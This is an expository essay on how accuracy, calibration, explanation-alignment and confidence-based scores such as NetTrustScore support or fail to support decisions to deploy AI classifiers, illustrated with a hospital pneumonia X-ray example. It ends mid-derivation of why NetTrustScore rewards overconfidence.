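# Scores of AI model trustworthiness as evidence for deployment decisions

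## What it means to trust a model, and what a score can add

A trustworthiness score is a number that people use to decide whether to rely on an AI model. It may measure how often the model answers test cases correctly, how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, or how closely its explanations resemble the reasons a person would give. Buyers, developers and regulators use these scores because a modern model consists of millions or billions of numerical settings, and nobody can read a decision rule directly from them.

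A hospital might have to decide whether to accept an image classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The vendor reports 93% accuracy on a test set and supplies saliency maps, which use colour to mark the parts of each X-ray that supposedly mattered to the classifier's answer.

The buyer cannot tell from the 93% accuracy how many pneumonia cases the classifier misses. Suppose the test set held 1,000 X-rays, 50 of them with pneumonia. The classifier made 70 mistakes. It may have caught all 50 cases and raised 70 false alarms, or missed all 50 and raised 20. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would score 95%. The buyer also does not know whether the test images resemble those from its own patients and scanners, whether the maps show what the classifier used, or what its radiologists will do when the classifier disagrees with them. Nobody has said how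 many missed cases the hospital should accept.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A model is trustworthy to the degree that it does what its users rely on it to do, in the conditions where they use it. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the model, and it can be high when trustworthiness is low, or the reverse. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties both ideas to a "contract", a stated behaviour that the user counts on. A classifier may meet the contract "find pneumonia on images from the fixed scanner" but not "find it on images from the portable machine at the bedside", so its trustworthiness can only be judged against a stated contract. On the paper's account, trust also requires the user to perceive a risk, so a radiologist who already knows the answer and clicks "agree" is not trusting the model.

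The vendor's package encourages two kinds of trust in the classifier. The accuracy figure shows the hospital how the classifier behaved in a test. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust based on such evidence extrinsic, and observe that it is in essence trust in the test. The saliency maps encourage intrinsic trust, which is based on how the model reaches its answers. For this, a clear picture is not enough. The user has to understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning has to match what the user already regards as good reasoning.

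Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would fall if the trustworthiness fell. The same paper gives an example of trust that fails this condition. A company with a large budget tends to produce both a better model and a more polished interface. A buyer who trusts the model because of the interface may be right that the model is good, but would have trusted a worse model with the same interface just as much. The definition suggests measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. A hospital could try a rough version by showing its purchasing committee maps from a deliberately damaged classifier. If the members found those equally reassuring, the original maps had given them no reason to trust the original classifier. But trust might also stay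 the same because the users had too little contact with the model to notice any change.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, and reliance as acting on the other party's advice. A doctor on a night shift with no radiologist on call, for example, may rely on a classifier she does not trust. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

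Given these definitions, a rise in trust is not in itself a good result, and with a bad model it is better for trust to fall. In the earlier example, the classifier gets 930 of 1,000 X-rays right. If a radiologist overrules it 60 times, correctly in 40 cases and mistakenly in 20, the final readings are right in 950 cases. If the vendor then adds attractive explanations, and her trust rises so much that she stops overruling the classifier, the final readings are right in only 930. Her trust and her agreement with the classifier have both gone up, but 20 more patients get a wrong reading. If most of her overrulings had been mistakes, the same rise in trust would have helped. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people working with AI advice and concluded that measures of trust do not show whether reliance was appropriate.

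The view that trust should follow trustworthiness is old in automation research. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) cites Lee and See (2004) for it. Researchers often call such trust "calibrated", which differs from the calibration of a model's confidence, explained below.

### The terms behind the evidence

A saliency map estimates how much each part of an input, such as each pixel, mattered to the model's output. For an X-ray that a classifier labels "pneumonia", the map might highlight the lower right lung. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat such a map as a claim about the model, so someone can check it. One check is to blank out the highlighted area and run the classifier again. If the answer does not change, the area probably mattered less than the map indicated.

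A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but not in the conditions of use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give an example close to the hospital's case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a classifier on chest X-rays from two institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, so an image's origin was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. A classifier could also identify an image's institution from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time.

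The study reports its results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The trained classifier reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so 0.815 is imprecise, and hospitals differ in many ways that could affect the result. Zech and colleagues therefore also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When the rates were equal, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. When the rates differed tenfold, its home score rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the classifier had learned to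 use the hospital as a clue.

Current models still have this problem. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add one disease at a time to chest X-rays that had shown none. Every model they tested, including two trained very broadly on X-rays, also changed its predictions for diseases the generator had not been asked to add. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because for most of the diseases the generator also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50% of images. Cooke and colleagues still conclude that current models frequently use the signs of one disease as a shortcut to predicting another, though in reporting this test they say only that all the models "likely" do so.

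Whether a saliency map would expose a shortcut depends on its faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing or expected the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. To show how much the two can differ, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat-map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with the map than without it, because highlighted punctuation looks implausible and makes them doubt the answer, even though the map contains no true information about how the system reached that answer.

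The opposite case, a map that looks absurd but is faithful to the model, matters more to a buyer. For example, a map might highlight the small letter "L" that marks the patient's left side in the corner of an X-ray. If the map is faithful, it shows that the model relies on the marker, which the buyer needs to know. A vendor who selects only the maps that radiologists find sensible will leave it out.

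People cannot tell which of the maps are faithful by looking at them, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of such tests can vary across tasks and models. Any score of explanation alignment, the average agreement between the features a model appears to use and those a human marks as relevant, has the same problem.

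Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a classifier gives a hundred patients an 80% probability of pneumonia, about eighty of them should have it. A calibrated model's confidence shows its user which answers to check, so even a model with poor overall accuracy can be worth consulting on the cases where it is confident. A model can easily lose calibration when it is used in a new setting. Zech and colleagues plotted predicted against observed pneumonia across their hospitals and found slopes from 0.047 to 10.4. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rise at the same rate. A program can also be well calibrated but useless, such as one that gives every patient a 1% probability of pneumonia at a hospital where 1% of X-rays show it.

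### Readable scores and valid ones

A score is readable when its unit and range are known and it comes with a comparison that a layperson can check. "The classifier missed 6 of last winter's 50 pneumonia cases, and the radiologists on duty missed 9 of the same 50" meets all three conditions. An AUC of 0.931 has a known range, but few people outside statistics could say what a gain of 0.01 would mean for a patient. The vendor's 93% has a clear unit and range but no comparison, and it looks less impressive beside the 95% that a program would score by always giving the same answer.

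A score that is easy to read may still be invalid, meaning that it does not support the conclusions people draw from it. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main measure of progress in image recognition, and its contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) show in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that, under this rule, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. Five sensible guesses about a dog on a street, naming similar breeds, a mailbox and a street sign, earn nothing if the one official label is missing. The resulting percentage is therefore only a loose measure of how well a model recognises pictures.

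*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looked for this kind of failure across 56 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as the format of the score, correlated more strongly with one another than with benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Repeating the test does not help because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can give the same score every time while covering only part of its subject.

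### Three inferences from a score to a decision

Three inferences lie between "93%" and a decision to switch the classifier on:

1. Measurement: the number measures the property it names.
2. Transfer: the property holds in the conditions of use.
3. Acceptability: the remaining risk is acceptable.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, who adapt the theory of psychological and educational testing to machine learning, write the general pattern as M ∧ A → I. A measurement M supports an inference I only when combined with assumptions A, and whoever draws the inference must provide evidence for those assumptions.

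Measuring accuracy requires a fair and large enough sample of test images that were not used in training. With 200 images, sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 89% and 97%; with 10,000, the margin is half a percentage point. The labels must also be correct. In the study by Zech and colleagues, software extracted most of the labels from written radiology reports, so a score against those labels partly measures agreement with the software. Statistical theory helps quantify the sampling error. Measurements on datasets show whether a score agrees with related measures and differs from unrelated ones, a check that *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) counts among the basic evidence for any test. Researchers can test whether the score tracks the intended property at all by damaging a model and seeing whether its score falls.

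The pneumonia classifier performed worse when transferred to a new setting. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, COVID-19 classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original method, models did about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. A stable ranking would help the hospital choose between two vendors, but the hospital still wouldn't know how often the better model would be wrong on its own wards.

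The most direct dataset evidence on transfer comes from external validation, which tests the finished model on data from places or periods not used to build it. Field studies and trials add working conditions that a dataset lacks. Experiments with people are also relevant to transfer when a person reads the output before any action is taken. Local tests can easily be too small. If 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, a thousand X-rays contain about ten cases, too few to estimate the model's miss rate precisely.

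Whether a model is acceptable depends on more than its accuracy. The classifier with 70 false alarms and the one with 50 missed pneumonias have the same score, but few hospitals would consider them equally acceptable. Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions for a sound decision rule from the test theorist Michael Kane. The rule must reflect the value of the possible outcomes, be fair across groups, and have no harmful effects on the wider system. They add that a valid interpretation of a score does not by itself justify acting on it. Trials that measure harm to patients, and monitoring after deployment, provide evidence about the size of the remaining risk. Past release decisions show what level of risk organisations have accepted, but not whether that level was right.

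*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) states the principle that evidence for one inference and evidence for the next do not automatically justify the two in sequence, because the conclusion of the first may not match the premise of the second. Suppose the vendor has shown that the classifier alone is 93% accurate on archived images, and a university has shown that radiologists with an AI tool miss fewer pneumonias. Both findings can be correct, but they can be combined only if the university tested this classifier, or one shown to be equivalent, on comparable patients and with a comparable display.

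Reynolds gives an example from legal research in which such a join failed. Vendors advertised their research tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them, but a later independent evaluation found invented content in responses to more than 17% of queries. A hospital can avoid some of these joins by testing the whole arrangement, with its own radiologists reading its own X-rays alongside the classifier. If that study were large enough, the hospital would have little need for the vendor's 93% figure.

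## Scores that compare a model's explanations with human ones

The hospital considering the pneumonia classifier has saliency maps from the vendor as well as an accuracy figure. Its radiologists could check a few dozen maps to see whether the coloured areas fall where they would look themselves. This is slow, and a few explanations are a poor guide to the rest. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, tested this on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had an importance of 0.48 on a scale from -1 to 1. Only 3.1% of words more positive than "memorable" had an importance of at least 0.48, though a reader might expect all of them to. To make a rule that held for 90% of these words, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range from 0.48 to 1 to -0.01 to 1, which left the rule with very little content.

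One remedy is to compare every saliency map with a human explanation and average the results. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) proposes reporting this average alongside accuracy, as a measure of how often a model makes its decisions for the right reasons.

### Computing explanation alignment

The calculation has five steps:

1. For each test image, mark the pixels that matter to a person. These form the human mask.
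2. Run a saliency method to give every pixel an importance score.
3. Choose a threshold and keep the pixels above it. These form the salient region.
4. Measure how well the salient region agrees with the human mask.
5. Average the agreement over all the images.

Bang and colleagues measure agreement in two ways. Intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one of them:

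IoU = |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|

H is the human mask, S is the salient region, and the bars mean "number of pixels in". The IoU ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). Suppose the human mask has 20 pixels, the salient region has 30, and 10 pixels belong to both. Then 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 pixels belong to at least one region, and the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25.

The Pointing Game (PG) skips the threshold and uses only the pixel with the highest importance:

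PG = 1 if the most important pixel lies in H, and 0 if it does not

Explanation alignment (EA) is the average of either measure over N images, where A₁ is the agreement on the first image, A₂ on the second, and so on:

EA = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

With the Pointing Game, this average is simply the percentage of images in which the top pixel falls inside the human mask.

The person running the test makes several choices that affect the score. In the example above, a stricter threshold might shrink the salient region from 30 pixels to 12, with 8 of them inside the mask. The IoU would rise from 0.25 to 8/24 = 0.33, although the model is the same. Bang and colleagues chose their thresholds by looking at maps. For Vanilla Gradients, a saliency method that estimates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, they kept pixels more than one standard deviation above the mean. Cutting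 at the mean gave broad, unfocused regions, and cutting at two standard deviations above it sometimes left too little to measure. For Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal layers to locate the broad area that mattered, they kept everything above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The human mask also rests on an assumption that a person would recognise an image by using the whole object and nothing else. Nobody in these experiments asked people why they recognised an image. For handwritten digits, the mask was every pixel belonging to the digit. For photographs of objects, it was a box that annotators had drawn to show where the object was. For high-stakes uses such as medical imaging, Bang and colleagues suggest that annotators could mark the important regions by hand.

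### Where the two measures come from

*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) introduced the use of IoU to compare a model's reasons with human ones. It also calculates two other ratios. Ground truth coverage is the share of the human mask that was salient to the model, which is 10/20 = 0.5 in the worked example. Saliency coverage is the share of the salient region inside the human mask, which is 10/30 = 0.33.

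These ratios distinguish cases that have the same IoU. If the salient region has only 5 pixels, all inside the 20-pixel human mask, the IoU is 5/20 = 0.25, the same as before, but saliency coverage is now 1. On a chest X-ray, the two cases could be a classifier that used a small part of the diseased area and one that used half of it along with a good deal of background.

Boggust and colleagues combined the three ratios with whether the model's answer was right, and found eight recurring patterns. In one, the model gives the right answer but its explanation has low agreement with the human one, as when it identified a snowmobile from a helmet. In another, it gives a wrong answer despite high agreement. For example, it answered "motor scooter" for a photograph labeled "moped", mostly because the label was ambiguous.

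They then spent 30 minutes going through examples of each pattern with a dermatologist, using a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. In some images, the salient region included both the lesion and the skin around it. This interested the dermatologist, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge, and the model might be detecting changes that doctors miss. In other images, the model had relied only on the surrounding skin or on stray objects. Some of these objects appeared only in the dataset's benign images, so they helped the model classify those images, but relying on them in a clinic would be dangerous. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many such images there were.

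This is a single conversation, and Boggust and colleagues did not test the model on new patients to check the dermatologist's verdict. It does show an expert using the scores to sort images and then interpreting the mismatches. The dermatologist read one kind of mismatch as a possible discovery and another as a defect, although both would lower the model's average IoU.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) devised the Pointing Game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to compare methods of making maps. They gave each method the name of an object in a photograph and counted a hit if the highest point of its map landed on that object. They noted that the game does not measure whether the classifier's answers are correct.

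In the Pointing Game, a player who always pointed at the centre of the image would score 69.5% on PASCAL VOC07, a standard collection of photographs. One of the real methods, applied to one of the classifiers, scored 68.1%. On COCO, a collection with many crowded scenes, pointing at the centre scored 27.7%. A score of 70% could therefore be worthless or impressive, depending on the size and position of the objects, so a buyer should ask for the centre score on the same images.

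### Tests on models with known shortcuts

Bang and colleagues tested whether explanation alignment detects spurious correlations by building a model that had learned one. They added a coloured box of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one training set, the colour matched the digit, so every 0 had a red box, every 1 an orange box, and so on. In the other, the colours were random. They trained one model on each set and tested both on images in which the colour matched the digit.

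The random-colour model reached 98.1% accuracy and the matched-colour model 99.6%, so a buyer choosing on accuracy alone would have picked the matched-colour model. The random-colour model did better on the Pointing Game, with its top pixel on the digit in 69.9% of images, compared with 4.8% for the matched-colour model. Its mean IoU with the digit was also higher, at 0.294 compared with 0.087. When the researchers used the box instead of the digit as the mask, the matched-colour model had its top pixel there in 93.7% of images and the random-colour model in practically none. The box fills only about 3% of the image, so chance cannot explain the 93.7%.

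The researchers also tested both models on images with randomised box colours. The matched-colour model fell to 46.1% accuracy, while the random-colour model stayed at 98.1%. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that the matched-colour model depended on colour, because it doesn't rely on a saliency map. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10% accuracy, so the matched-colour model must also have learned something about the digits' shapes, even though its top pixel was on a digit only 4.8% of the time.

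The random-colour model's top pixel was on the black background, rather than the digit or the box, in about 30% of images. A rule that required a score of 80% would have rejected this model, even though it was right 98.1% of the time whether or not the colours matched.

The second test used a bias found in real photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, people with black hair are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. Bang and colleagues exaggerated this to a ratio of 100 to 1 in one training set and 10 to 1 in the test set, and trained a second model on photographs without the bias. The biased model detected smiles with 93.6% accuracy and the unbiased model with 91.8%. The biased model's top pixel was never on the mouth, while the unbiased model's was on the mouth in 26.3% of images. On test photographs with balanced hair colour, the biased model's accuracy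 fell to 66.2%. Its accuracy was 15.0% and 47.0% for the two combinations of hair colour and expression that were rare in training. The unbiased model scored at least 90% on every combination.

Bang and colleagues see the main advantage of their score as that testers don't need to know in advance which misleading clues a model might use. Testers must suspect that the model relies on hair colour before they can build the balanced test set, but they can compute explanation alignment knowing only that a smile involves the mouth. This benefits a hospital that cannot list every clue an X-ray might contain.

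Both tests favoured the score in one respect, however, because the shortcut lay outside the human mask. The researchers put the coloured box in the corner so that it could be told apart from the digit in the maps. They acknowledge that a shortcut can also lie inside the object. If every apple in the training data is red, a model may recognise apples by colour alone, and its top pixel will still be on the apple. The pneumonia classifier could have the same fault. If two hospitals' scanners produce different contrast, the difference affects the lungs as much as the rest of the X-ray, so a classifier that used it to identify the hospital could get a perfect score on a lung mask.

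A bad model can also get a high score from a misleading map, because an explanation that matches human expectations is not necessarily correct, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

### A pass mark for smile detectors

Suppose a buyer of smile detectors decides from these results to accept any model whose top pixel is on the mouth in at least 20% of photographs. This rule would accept the unbiased model and reject the biased one. A further experiment by Bang and colleagues shows what else the rule would reject. They trained three more models of the same design on the unbiased data and compared their maps with five regions of the face. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which each model's top pixel fell in each region. Skin includes the other facial regions, so the percentages overlap.

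| Model | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Hair | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.09% | 99.4% |
| B | 92% | 0.18% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 0.20% | 99.9% |

Model B would fail along with the hair-biased model, even though its accuracy is within about a point of the other two, nothing in its training data favoured using hair colour, and its top pixel was almost never on hair. Bang and colleagues point out that people can also recognise a smile without seeing the mouth, for instance from the cheeks and eyes.

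The figures from the two smile experiments are not strictly comparable because the researchers defined the mouth region differently. In the earlier experiment, they inferred it from points marking the left and right sides of the mouth. For models A, B and C, they used detailed outlines of each part of the face. The earlier method might have produced a larger region that included some of B's top pixels, so B could have scored higher than 0.18% under it. The later experiment also doesn't prove that B is sound, because a model with an overall accuracy of 92% could still rely on some other shortcut that nobody looked for.

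The buyer could widen the mask to the whole face, but the test would then barely distinguish the three models, which all score above 99% on skin. A whole-face mask could also accept a model that uses bad evidence from the right area, such as eyebrow colour as a clue to hair colour, and the biased model's maps did often highlight eyebrows. A narrow mask, however, rejects models that use other reasonable evidence. To choose between the masks, the buyer needs to know which features are legitimate, and the dataset does not include that information.

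The comparison is more useful for describing the models than for grading them. A, B and C look interchangeable on accuracy, but the maps suggest that they would fail in different conditions. Bang and colleagues propose that where people are likely to wear face masks, a buyer might prefer a model that doesn't rely on the mouth. But masks usually cover the nose too, so B might do no better than A, and the buyer would have to test both on masked faces to find out.

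### What changed the score across 195 models

The experiments with digits and smiles involved a handful of models, so to see how the score behaves more generally, Bang and colleagues calculated it for 195 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The models had 1 million to 200 million parameters (adjustable numerical settings), and their accuracies spanned more than 25 percentage points. The researchers used Vanilla Gradients for all 195 and Grad-CAM for the 150 with the type of layer it requires.

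The models' IoU scores ranged from 0 to 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so a score of 0.2 would be near the top of one range and near the bottom of the other. Transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, scored lower than convolutional networks, which scan it with small filters. This is at least partly because Vanilla Gradients tends to highlight rectangular blocks in transformers, and Bang and colleagues conclude that scores for the two types of network are not directly comparable. Other researchers have found that saliency methods can give inconsistent or misleading maps, and averaging over many images does not remove an error that recurs in all of them.

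The choice between IoU and the Pointing Game made less difference. The two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.902 (1 means identical order). This suggests that the choice of formula has little effect on a comparison. The agreement is weaker evidence that the comparison is right, because both formulas use the same maps and boxes, and a fault in the maps or the boxes would distort both scores.

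High accuracy often did not come with high alignment. One convolutional network with 85% accuracy had its top pixel on the object in 45% of images, while another with 63% accuracy did so in 78%. Bang and colleagues think the less accurate network benefited from the large boxes in ImageNet, which even an unfocused map can easily hit. Among three other models with 81 to 82% accuracy, mean IoU ranged from 0.35 to 0.57. The score clearly contains information that accuracy does not, but some of that information is about the boxes.

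The part of the study most relevant to a deployment decision found no correlation between a model's explanation alignment on ImageNet and how well it adapted to new material. A correlation would be expected if models with human-like reasons learn more general lessons. Bang and colleagues tested this by taking the features each model had learned from ImageNet and training a simple classifier on them to label CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, with one training example per category.

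They suggest that the score may not predict how well a model generalises, or that CIFAR-100 may be too easy a test because its pictures usually contain a single object. The experiment also differs from the hospital's problem, where a finished classifier is used on new patients without retraining any part of it. The lack of a correlation is therefore only weak evidence against using the score to predict performance on new wards. But a vendor who wanted to use it that way would need positive evidence, which this study does not provide.

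### Scores for written explanations

A language model usually explains its answer in sentences, so there are no pixels to compare. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the sentences with a list of criteria that experts use. Its score measures expert alignment, the extent to which an explanation refers to what an expert would consider important. The paper treats this as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

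A language model first searched the literature and drafted criteria for seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology. Ten experts then corrected the lists. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, one criterion is that age over 65 raises the risk. To score an explanation, a second language model, GPT-5-mini, splits it into single claims and discards those that are unsupported by the patient's data or irrelevant to the answer. It groups the remaining claims under the criteria they relate to, and gives each group 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, discarded claims get 0, and the final score is the average over all claims.

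An explanation might make five claims: the patient is 72, has a high temperature, has a fast pulse, seems anxious, and may have travelled recently. The first three might fully match expert criteria and earn 1 each. Anxiety matches none of the criteria and the travel is speculation, so both earn 0. The score is 3/5 = 0.6.

The score is averaged over claims, not criteria, so an explanation that mentions only the patient's age could score 1. The score also depends more on whether a claim's topic is relevant than on whether its conclusion is sound. Havaldar and colleagues give full marks both to "at risk as they are 72" and to "NOT at risk as they are 37", and a model could give either explanation while overlooking much stronger evidence for the opposite answer.

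The study tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 cases from each task. When the models were simply asked for an answer and an explanation, scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 for recognising emotions in online comments and from 0.36 to 0.56 for predicting sepsis. More elaborate prompts generally did not raise the scores. The gap between tasks is hard to interpret because each task has its own list of criteria, and some lists may be harder to satisfy.

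Most correlations between expert alignment and accuracy were small or statistically insignificant. Havaldar and colleagues take this as a sign that today's high-performing models do not rely on expert reasoning. Their measurements do not establish this, because T-FIX scores the text a model writes, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The safer conclusion is that a doctor cannot judge whether an answer is correct by how expert the explanation sounds.

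The evidence that GPT-5-mini scores the explanations properly is also limited. Six doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the experts, checked 35 explanations and broadly agreed with GPT-5-mini. The experts reviewed only 10 to 20 claims per task. GPT-5-mini was itself one of the six models tested, although the rankings stayed consistent when the researchers tried two other scoring models on three of the tasks.

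Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, try to include faithfulness in the score. Their measure combines a plausibility score P with a faithfulness score F, both between 0 and 1. It takes the average of the two and subtracts a penalty for the difference between them:

LExT = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)²/(2(P + F)) = 2PF/(P + F)

LExT is the harmonic mean of plausibility and faithfulness, so it stays low if either score is low. It was applied to six fairly small language models, three of them trained specially for medicine, on two sets of medical questions. Gemma, a general-purpose model, scored 0.79 for plausibility and 0.23 for faithfulness on QPain, a set of cases about treating pain. Its LExT score was 0.36, whereas a plain average would be 0.51. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Gemma scored 0.65 for faithfulness and 0.69 for LExT. A buyer who saw only the PubMedQA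 result would think much better of Gemma's explanations than its results on patient cases justify.

The medically trained models did not do better as a group. MMed-Llama3 had the highest published accuracy on PubMedQA, at 80%, but its LExT score was 0.52. Gemma had the best LExT score, with 66% accuracy. As with images, ranking models by their explanations gave a different order from ranking them by their answers.

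How much that order means depends on how P and F are calculated. Plausibility is the average of correctness, which compares the model's explanation with an expert's, and consistency, which is 1 minus the variance of that similarity when the question is repeated or reworded. Because similarity is between 0 and 1, its variance is usually small and consistency is almost always close to 1. In these tests, consistency never fell below 0.96. In one example, a model's similarity to the expert dropped from 0.87 on the first attempt to 0.32 on the fifth, when it produced nonsense. If the other three attempts had matched the first, consistency would still be about 0.95. Consistency therefore adds nearly half a point to every model's plausibility score almost automatically.

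The tests of faithfulness are indirect. In one, a larger model rewrites the explanation to argue for the opposite answer, and the tested model scores higher if it changes its answer. Shailya and colleagues regard this as adapting to contrary evidence, but a model that accepted any argument would get full marks. Another test removes the keywords the model named as important and rewards the answer "Unknown". Meditron, one of the medical models, did well on this test for QPain, apparently because it often answers "Unknown" anyway, but its overall faithfulness was the lowest of the six. A hospital would therefore learn more from the separate results than from the combined score.

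### Using an alignment score in a purchase

Suppose the hospital has two pneumonia classifiers of the same network type, both 93% accurate. Its radiologists outline the lungs on several hundred of the hospital's X-rays, and an engineer runs the same saliency method with the same threshold on both classifiers. The pixel rated most important falls inside the lungs in 85% of images for the first classifier and 40% for the second. Always choosing the centre of the image would score 30%.

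The second classifier now needs closer examination. If many of its top pixels are on the letter that marks the patient's left side, the engineer can cover the letter and run the classifier again. A sharp drop in accuracy would be a strong reason to reject the classifier, just as the drop to 46.1% was for the model that had learned box colours. If accuracy doesn't drop sharply, the maps may be wrong, or the classifier may be able to use other clues when the letter is covered, and the hospital would have to investigate further.

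The first classifier's alignment score of 85% is not enough to approve it. To set any pass mark, including 85%, the hospital would need a study that recorded the alignment scores of many classifiers and then counted their errors on new patients. Bang and colleagues' experiments do not include such a study. Until someone does one, the hospital would have to assess the first classifier by its errors on the hospital's own X-rays.

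## Scores built from confidence, task results and behaviour

Counting errors on the hospital's own X-rays leaves out how confident the classifier was. A wrong answer of "no pneumonia" counts as one error whether the classifier gave it with 51% or 99% confidence. A radiologist would probably look again at the X-ray in the first case, but might not in the second. Some scores therefore take into account the model's confidence as well as whether it was right.

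### How NetTrustScore works

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020) proposed a score of this kind for neural networks, NetTrustScore, in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*. They imagined someone answering questions in front of a judge who knows the answers. The judge trusts this person less the more confident he is in a wrong answer. The judge also trusts him less the more he hesitates over a right answer, an assumption that causes problems later.

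The calculation starts with a single answer, which the model gives with confidence C, between 0 and 1:

Trust in one answer = C^α if the answer is right, and (1 − C)^β if it is wrong

The exponents α and β let the user adjust the reward and the penalty. Wong and colleagues set both to 1, so an answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.8 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Each label's score is the average over all the questions for which that label is correct, and the scores for all the labels make up the "trust spectrum". NetTrustScore, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average of the label scores, weighted by how often each label occurs.

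The spectrum is useful in itself because it scores each class separately. The pneumonia classifier would get one score for X-rays with pneumonia and another for X-rays without it, so good results on the healthy majority would not mask a failure to detect most pneumonias. Wong and colleagues tested four image-recognition networks on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and found that all four scored low on "screen" and "monitor", which are hard to tell apart, while their scores on "teapot" differed widely.

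| Network | Right answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |

The score can be calculated from the other columns. For ResNet-50, 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × (1 − 0.565) is about 0.78. NetTrustScore ranks the four networks in the same order as plain accuracy, so a buyer who wanted only a ranking could have used accuracy alone in this test. ResNet-50 ranked first even though it was the most confident of the four when wrong.

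A follow-up paper, *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020), splits the score into one for questions the network got right and one for those it got wrong. ResNet-50 scored 0.887 and 0.435, compared with 0.845 and 0.507 for MobileNet-V2. MobileNet-V2 was less confident in its mistakes, which would make them easier for a person to catch. For some uses, that might matter more than the seven extra right answers per hundred from ResNet-50. The paper also breaks the score down by pairs of correct label and answer given, which shows where a network is confidently wrong, as ResNet-50 was when it confused street signs and switches.

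### Why it rewards overconfidence

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. One always states 99% confidence and the other always states 90%, which makes it perfectly calibrated. With both exponents at 1, their scores are:

Always 99%: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

Always 90%: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.82

The overconfident model wins easily. A model that claimed to be certain every time would do better still, at 0.9.

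This is not a quirk of the numbers. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

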